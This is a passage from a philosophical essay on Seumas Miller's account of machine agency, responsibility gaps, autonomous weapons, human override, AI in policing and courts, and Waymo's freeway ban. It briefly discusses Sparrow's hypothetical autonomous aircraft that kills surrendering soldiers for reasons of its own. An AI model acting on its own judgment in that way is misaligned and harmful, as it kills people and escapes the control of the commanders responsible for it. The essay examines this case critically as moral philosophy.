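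Hakli and Mäkelä agree with Miller about such hybrids. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, they argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible as members of a human–machine group either. But a machine could still change how responsible the human is. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues treat a person and the AI that helps them think as a coupled system. They argue that the AI can either extend the person's moral agency or undermine the person's autonomy and so reduce their responsibility.

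### Partners under supervision

Sven Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, counts both people and machines as agents but distinguishes them by what they can do. A self-driving car pursues goals using representations of its surroundings, follows traffic rules, and defers to people who can stop it or take over. It cannot discuss criticism of its driving and defend or change its conduct in response, so it is not a responsible agent.

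Nyholm argues that the car collaborates with people because they set its goals and supervise it. He compares the car to a child who rakes leaves on a parent's instructions while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but the two are doing it together. If an adult gets a child to help rob a bank, and the child holds the gun, the adult is the one responsible. Nyholm thinks commanders and engineers are similarly responsible for what a military robot does under their supervision.

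Miller could agree about who is responsible in the robbery and still reject the comparison between the child and the robot. The child wants the money and believes that the adult is helping to get it, so the two can meet all five conditions even if the child is too young to be responsible. On Miller's view, the robot has no such desires or beliefs. Nyholm and Miller therefore disagree mainly about whether performing the right functions is enough to be an agent.

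Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, grants Nyholm that the machines are agents under supervision, but denies that supervision makes them partners. He tests the idea that they are partners against several theories of joint action. Gilbert's theory requires commitments that only a moral agent could undertake, and Searle treats we-intentions as a biological phenomenon. Michael Bratman's theory is more promising for Nyholm, because it requires only that each party intends that *they* do something together, that their plans fit, and that both know this. But a passenger can intend to use the car to get home, while the car intends only to reach an address, without either intending that they drive there together.

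For Köhler, such a car is an instrument in the way a police dog or plough ox is. People use these animals for their own purposes even though the animals act. So an agent can still be an instrument, and Miller could drop his claim that machines have no intentional states without having to accept them as partners. But Miller's own theory is easier to satisfy than Bratman's, because it does not require anyone to intend a shared activity. The car's arrival would achieve the passenger's end and fulfil the car's function. If the passenger also contributes, perhaps by watching the road, the journey looks like one of Miller's joint action/doings.

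*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm, also compares human–AI interaction with Bratman's theory and concludes that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Person and machine depend on one another as partners would, but the machine has no commitment to the task. According to the paper, the legal risk arises when this difference matters, as it might when a user relies on an AI agent to persist with a job as a colleague would.

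### Robots and corporations

Christian List thinks machines could become responsible agents themselves, and he uses companies to make the idea less strange. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent the world, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on both. He argues that organised groups such as firms and courts meet this definition because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. He describes these groups as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

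To be responsible, an agent must also be able to make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, have the information it needs, and control what it does. List holds that some companies qualify, because they have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge their decisions and get reasons in reply. If a company can meet these conditions, List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not.

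Miller points out that corporations, unlike robots, consist partly of human beings, whose actions make up what the corporation does. These members are jointly morally responsible, and the law can hold the corporation liable on that basis. Miller can therefore explain why a corporation should be liable without supposing that it has a mind. This explanation does not extend to robots, because they have no members.

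List concedes that humans constitute a group agent but typically only cause an AI system to exist. He replies that this makes the machine *more* independent of people, as adults are of the parents who raised them. A company may get its ability to answer moral challenges from its members, but a machine could acquire the same ability by another mechanism, so having no human members does not rule out responsibility. However, companies are poor evidence that machines can be responsible, because every company that answers a moral challenge includes people who understand the challenge. List does not say that any existing AI system qualifies.

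Hakli and Mäkelä use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they argue that groups are not responsible in their own right, because the members design the group for their own purposes and control its actions. Robots can operate without continuous human control, so for them Hakli and Mäkelä rely on their argument from history instead. That argument would still apply if engineers gave a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, but Miller's would fail.

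Hakli and Mäkelä rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works twelve hours a day because she loves philosophy. Beth has other priorities until her dean has her brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. The two now think alike, but only Ann is autonomous. Mele argues that values can be compelled even if they replace nothing, as they would be if a devil created someone with values that the person could never give up. This matters for a new robot, which, unlike Beth, has no earlier values to erase. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot's most basic goals are compelled in this way. Even a robot that learns needs an objective, such as a reward to maximise, and it cannot discard the objective that guides its learning.

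This fits a language model less well than it fits a robot that keeps maximising a fixed reward. Developers use rewards to train a language model, but they do not usually leave the reward function running in the finished system. Researchers would have to study such a model to find out whether it has goals it cannot give up. People may also have goals they cannot give up, such as avoiding pain. Hakli and Mäkelä say that a value can be compelled even if no agent put it there, so they would have to show that a robot's fixed goals undermine its autonomy in a way that inborn human goals do not.

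## Who is responsible when a machine-learning system causes harm?

If machines cannot be responsible for the harm they cause, either some person is or nobody is. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but neither can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning. Matthias concluded that they cannot be responsible for that behaviour, and that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

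In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not by mistake. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine, and rejects all three. If the machine acted on ends of its own, he argues, nobody else is responsible for what it did, yet it is hard to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible. He also thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe this to our enemies and their families. He therefore concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

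### Miller's reply

Miller replies that unpredictability does not remove responsibility. Politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In his April 2025 policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller says there is no gap in moral responsibility, though there may be a legal one. In his October article on autonomous weapons, he says only that there is "arguably" no moral gap.

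Miller also appeals to a precautionary principle, which applies when people understand a system too poorly to tell whether it will comply with other moral principles, such as the ban on targeting civilians. If military leaders deploy such a system anyway, they are responsible for what goes wrong.

This is a good answer to Matthias, because someone who cannot predict what a machine will do can still know that it is unpredictable. But Sparrow already accepts this point, comparing a merely unpredictable weapon to long-range artillery, for which the commanding officer remains responsible. The responsibility gap he describes arises only if the weapon has reasons and ends of its own. Miller denies that it could, so his reply to Sparrow depends on his case against machine minds.

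In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) defends the commander's responsibility without relying on that case. He grants that an autonomous weapon can believe, decide and act, although it is not a moral agent. He offers a sufficient condition for control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave it and would not occur otherwise.

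Suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander controls whether there is any risk of bombing, but not whether the weapon bombs a particular convoy, because in similar situations it might attack another target or none. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer is clearly responsible, despite not controlling which victim dies.

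In Himmelreich's description, the commander controls whether the weapon is deployed and then bombs either some target or none. Since this happens only if the commander gives the order, the commander controls whether to release the weapon and create the risk. That control is enough to make the commander answerable, meaning obliged to explain the decision and perhaps to apologise. But a commander who took a reasonable risk did not choose to kill prisoners, so this control alone does not make the commander guilty of the war crime in Sparrow's example.

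Miller holds that weapons do not choose anything. If he is right, people can be held responsible for both the dangerous machine and the decision to use it. If the weapon did choose to kill its victims, nobody is responsible for that choice, so part of the responsibility gap remains.

### Liability and punishment

Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial. Miller says it cannot be the machine, because serious crimes usually require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as an intention to kill. Machines have only functional states, which he compares to those of the human immune system. He adds that nobody can punish a machine.

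The argument from intention does not cover every kind of liability. The law sometimes makes people or companies pay for harm they did not intend and could not have prevented, and a legislature could require an insurance fund to pay for harm done by a robot. Such a fund would compensate victims with money that people would still have to provide, but it would not show that the robot had done wrong.

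Miller proposes to close the remaining gaps by redesigning institutional roles, since a new role can create new moral responsibilities. For example, an army could require a named officer to approve every software update after testing. The army could then discipline or prosecute an officer who approved an untested update.

Miller also thinks there could be grounds for holding a whole unit criminally liable when its members are jointly to blame for a very bad outcome. The unit might include people who only failed to stop or report the others. Punishment could vary with each member's contribution, so commanders would usually be punished more severely than their subordinates.

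### Dividing responsibility in a drone crew

Miller's example of a drone crew killing a man who is planting a bomb shows how he would divide responsibility when people use an AI weapon. In his version with AI, software searches a large area and proposes targets. An analyst checks each proposal against close-up pictures, the commander decides whether to attack, and the operator locks the weapon onto the target. The machine then guides the weapon, because it can follow an evading vehicle better than a person.

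| Person | Individual responsibility |
|---|---|
| Soldier on the ground | Reporting what the man appears to be doing |
| Analysts | Identifying the target independently, without relying too heavily on the software |
| Commander | Accepting or rejecting the identification, giving the order and overseeing the operation |
| Operator | Firing, and refusing to fire if the attack would be unlawful |

All of them are also jointly morally responsible for the killing. Now suppose the man was mending a water pipe. The soldier reported honestly that he was digging, but the analysts accepted the software's label without checking the pictures. On Miller's account, the participants can still share responsibility for the death without being equally to blame. The analysts are most at fault. The commander is also at fault if he knew that they routinely skipped the check. The operator may not be to blame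 if nothing suggested that the identification was wrong.

Where military rules hold only the commander to account, Miller thinks there is a case for making institutional responsibility joint too when the outcome is very bad and could have been avoided.

### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Miller's verdict on a weapon depends on what people can do once they have activated it:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon cannot attack unless a person decides that it should. Miller assumes that this is permissible in principle in war, provided the attack complies with the laws of war.
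- **Human on the loop:** the weapon can attack without a further decision, but a person can override it. Miller permits this under restrictive conditions, and only where a weapon with a human in the loop would not be adequate.
- **Human out of the loop:** nobody can override the weapon. Miller would prohibit such weapons.

Miller would not allow any of these weapons in ordinary policing. He thinks using a weapon with a human in the loop might be justified for the targeted killing of terrorists in lawless areas outside a war, if there were no doubt about the target, no civilians nearby and no alternative that was less harmful.

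One reason Miller rejects weapons that nobody can override is that they are inconsistent with "meaningful human control", a phrase from the campaign to regulate autonomous weapons. He notes that the phrase can mean effective control, or control that a responsible person exercises in a morally correct way. Either way, control is a matter of degree. A weapon that learns may still be under human control if it cannot learn during a mission, has a short range and a small warhead, and operates far from civilians.

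He also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. But an override needs a communication link, and Himmelreich notes that keeping one open has operational disadvantages. Speed is another reason to leave people out. Sparrow predicted that a human operator could become a disadvantage as battles became faster, so the pressures that lead armies to buy robots would also lead them to give up human approval.

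Miller divides weapons with a human on the loop into three kinds, according to what the override makes possible:

1. People have enough time and information to judge each attack before it happens.
2. There are too many attackers to judge one by one, but people can stop the whole response. His example is a warship defending itself against a squadron of aircraft with no civilians nearby.
3. There is one attacker and there are civilians nearby. Someone could physically press the override, but there is no time for an informed judgement. His examples are a kamikaze pilot and a suicide bomber about to deliver a hugely destructive bomb to a city.

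The third kind is the hardest to defend, because Miller says that morality requires an informed judgement about the target and that nobody has time to make one. Even supposing that the machine has probably misidentified the attacker, he thinks that using the weapon could be justified because of what would happen if the machine were right. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an approaching aircraft carries a bomb that would kill 10,000 people, and that shooting it down would kill 20 people. On average, firing would prevent 1,000 deaths and cause 20.

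Commanders can make this calculation in advance and decide how likely an attack must be before the weapon fires. An operator with two seconds to react can't improve on it. The override may still help the operator shut down a weapon that is obviously malfunctioning, but it gives the operator no real control over this attack. So Miller places responsibility on the commanders who jointly decided to deploy the weapon. But if their judgement in advance can justify this weapon, he needs another reason to prohibit every weapon that lacks an override.

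### Can limits set in advance be enough?

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a weapon by deciding beforehand where, when and against what it may operate. In his example, an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or deploy it at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. They can also limit its range and make it switch itself off after an hour.

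Wood compares such a weapon to a grenade. A soldier who throws one into a building can't call it back or choose where each fragment goes, but still controls its use. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field, because their users could not rely on limits they had set earlier. He also assumes that users act in good faith.

Wood holds that a human in the loop can have less control than someone who sets careful limits on a weapon and then releases it. Software that recommends targets can lead an analyst to approve them without thinking. Miller recognises this danger when he says that analysts must resist relying too heavily on AI.

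Wood's argument is the stronger one for weapons that operate briefly in a small area. The comparison with a grenade weakens the longer a weapon operates. A grenade explodes within seconds, but during an hour-long search soldiers may surrender or civilians may arrive, and an override could then save them. Miller's prohibition is therefore most plausible for weapons that operate for a long time or over a wide area.

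### Responsibility on paper

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with a useless override can absorb the blame and protect the people who designed or deployed the system.

Miller's account partly avoids this problem. He holds operators responsible for failing to override a weapon when they had a practical chance to do so, and says institutions must design roles and equipment that let people exercise moral judgement. So an army should not blame an operator for failing to override a weapon when nobody could have done so in time. But Miller also says that many people share responsibility for the outcome, and an army could misuse this to punish the most junior of them. To prevent that,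 the army would have to record in advance who chose the weapon, who set its limits and how much time the operator would have.

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armies would enforce such rules. He is criticising a proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard that people should accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon unpredictably does. His evidence is also relevant to Miller's redesigned roles. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake but punished nobody. Chomanski cites an Amnesty International report which found that American military justice depends heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and that commanders decide whether a case goes to trial even when their own conduct may be in question.

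Chomanski sees the opposite danger if armies did enforce the rules. Officers might refuse to use a weapon that would save lives, because they would be blamed if it failed but not if they did nothing. He compares them to drug regulators. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months. A supervisor agreed that it was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

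Chomanski's evidence does not show that nobody is morally responsible, since people made the decisions in Kabul even though nobody was punished for them. But it weakens Miller's claim that redesigning roles can close the gaps in practice, because a new duty achieves little if the people who must enforce it have reasons not to. Investigators from outside the chain of command would help with the first danger, and penalties for unreasonable delay as well as reckless use would help with the second.

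### Police, courts and predictions

Miller extends the idea of shared responsibility to civilian uses of machine learning. His lecture slides, *Machine Learning, Morality and Law*, list those collectively responsible for legal outcomes when courts use such tools: designers, producers, operators, legislators, and users such as lawyers and judges. He says that people have a responsibility to understand an algorithm under some adequate description. They might know, for example, which features it uses, how much weight it gives them, and how often those features determined the result in past cases.

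Police often cannot meet this standard. In his 2019 article, Miller distinguishes profiling the unknown person who committed a particular crime from profiling the kind of person who tends to commit crimes. He objects to police using the second method to monitor ordinary citizens when they have no specific crime to investigate. He argues that the state in a liberal democracy should not look for evidence against people who have done nothing to raise suspicion. He is more willing to let police forces monitor their own officers for signs of corruption, because officers have chosen a job that gives them special powers.

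Machine learning makes the problem worse because it can find correlations that nobody understands. The police may monitor a citizen, Smith, when neither he nor the officers know which of his features made him a suspect, so he can't challenge the reason and they can't check it. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, defends profiling as inevitable and largely unobjectionable. He cites a case in which customs officials searched a man named Sokolow because he matched the profile of a drug courier, and found drugs. Miller finds this defense unconvincing for machine-learning profiles, because the police may not know what justifies them. An officer must also be able to set a profile aside when it gives an absurd result, such as when the person who matches it has a solid alibi.

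Divorce software predicts how a court would divide property or decide custody, so that couples can settle without paying for a trial. Miller thinks it could be hugely beneficial where there are many similar cases and fairly clear rules. But past cases include mistakes by lawyers and magistrates, and the software can learn to repeat them. If a couple simply accepts its prediction, nobody hears the arguments that might have exposed the mistake.

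Miller gives the example of Rachel, a company vice-president whose long hours have left her little time for her six-year-old son. She loses her job just as her partner leaves her. She now has time for her son and enough money for a few years, but software predicts that she will not get custody. If she gives up because of the prediction, the outcome of her case will in effect have been based on a pattern in other people's lives.

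It is less clear that everyone on Miller's list would be *jointly* responsible for Rachel's loss. In his theory, joint responsibility comes from joint action, and a magistrate who made a mistake ten years ago shared no goal with the software's designers. The designers might be responsible for failing to test for such mistakes, and Rachel's lawyer for failing to question the prediction, but these could be separate failures. Miller would have to show that they were part of a joint action or a joint omission.

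### Could software have predicted the Robert Black ruling?

Miller's main example of the limits of legal prediction is the 1994 trial of Robert Black for the murders of three girls. Black was already serving a life sentence for abducting another girl. Detectives used wage records and fuel receipts from his job as a delivery driver to place him near each abduction, but they had no forensic evidence or confession. The defence wanted each murder treated separately, but the judge let the prosecution present them as a series, together with the abduction he was imprisoned for and an attempted one, because they all showed the same distinctive method. The jury convicted him.

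Miller accepts that a computer could have found the pattern, but he argues that it could not have predicted the decision to let the jury use it. He says that no court had allowed such a link between cases before, so there were no earlier rulings to learn from. Considered separately, each case would have led to a prediction of "not guilty".

The Black ruling was less novel than Miller suggests. In 1915, an English court tried George Joseph Smith for drowning a woman he had married, and let the jury hear that two of his later brides had also died in their baths. Even if some features of the Black ruling were new, a new ruling can be predictable. The prosecutors in Black presumably brought the case because they thought they had a reasonable chance of persuading the judge. They had no identical past cases to count, but they could reason from general principles and partial similarities. Miller's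 argument works against software that only matches new cases to old outcomes, but it does not show that a system able to assess legal arguments would fail.

Tests of language models give Miller some support on a different point. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, although it influenced the judges. Posner and Saran changed the model's instructions to try to make it decide more like the judges, but this didn't work.

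The result suggests that GPT-4o lacked a kind of discretion that human judges exercise, but it does not show that the judges decided better. Sympathy can help a judge notice what is special about a case, but it can also bias the decision. GPT-4o is also much weaker than the models of late 2026, and it did not have to predict an unprecedented ruling in the experiment. A closer test of Miller's claim would be to train a model only on material from before a surprising judgment, give it both sides' arguments, and compare its forecast with those of experienced lawyers.

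### Waymo's driverless cars

Miller's principles also apply to a recent case, although this application is not his. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

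On Miller's view, the cars are not responsible, and neither are passengers who had no control over the driving and no reason to expect the problem. The people at Waymo who designed, tested and deployed the cars are responsible if they knew or should have known that the cars might mishandle a closure. Anyone who decides to return the cars to freeways will now know about this failure, and so will the state officials who give permission. Those officials will share responsibility if they allow the cars back without adequate evidence that Waymo has fixed the problem.

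In his slides, Miller goes further and says that autonomous cars ought to have a driver on the loop. Waymo's safety record makes this harder to defend. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This does not show whether a supervising driver would make the cars safer still, but given this record, Miller would need evidence that one would. California's restriction instead works like the limits Wood recommends for weapons. It keeps the cars out of a setting they have handled badly and does not depend on someone taking the wheel in time.
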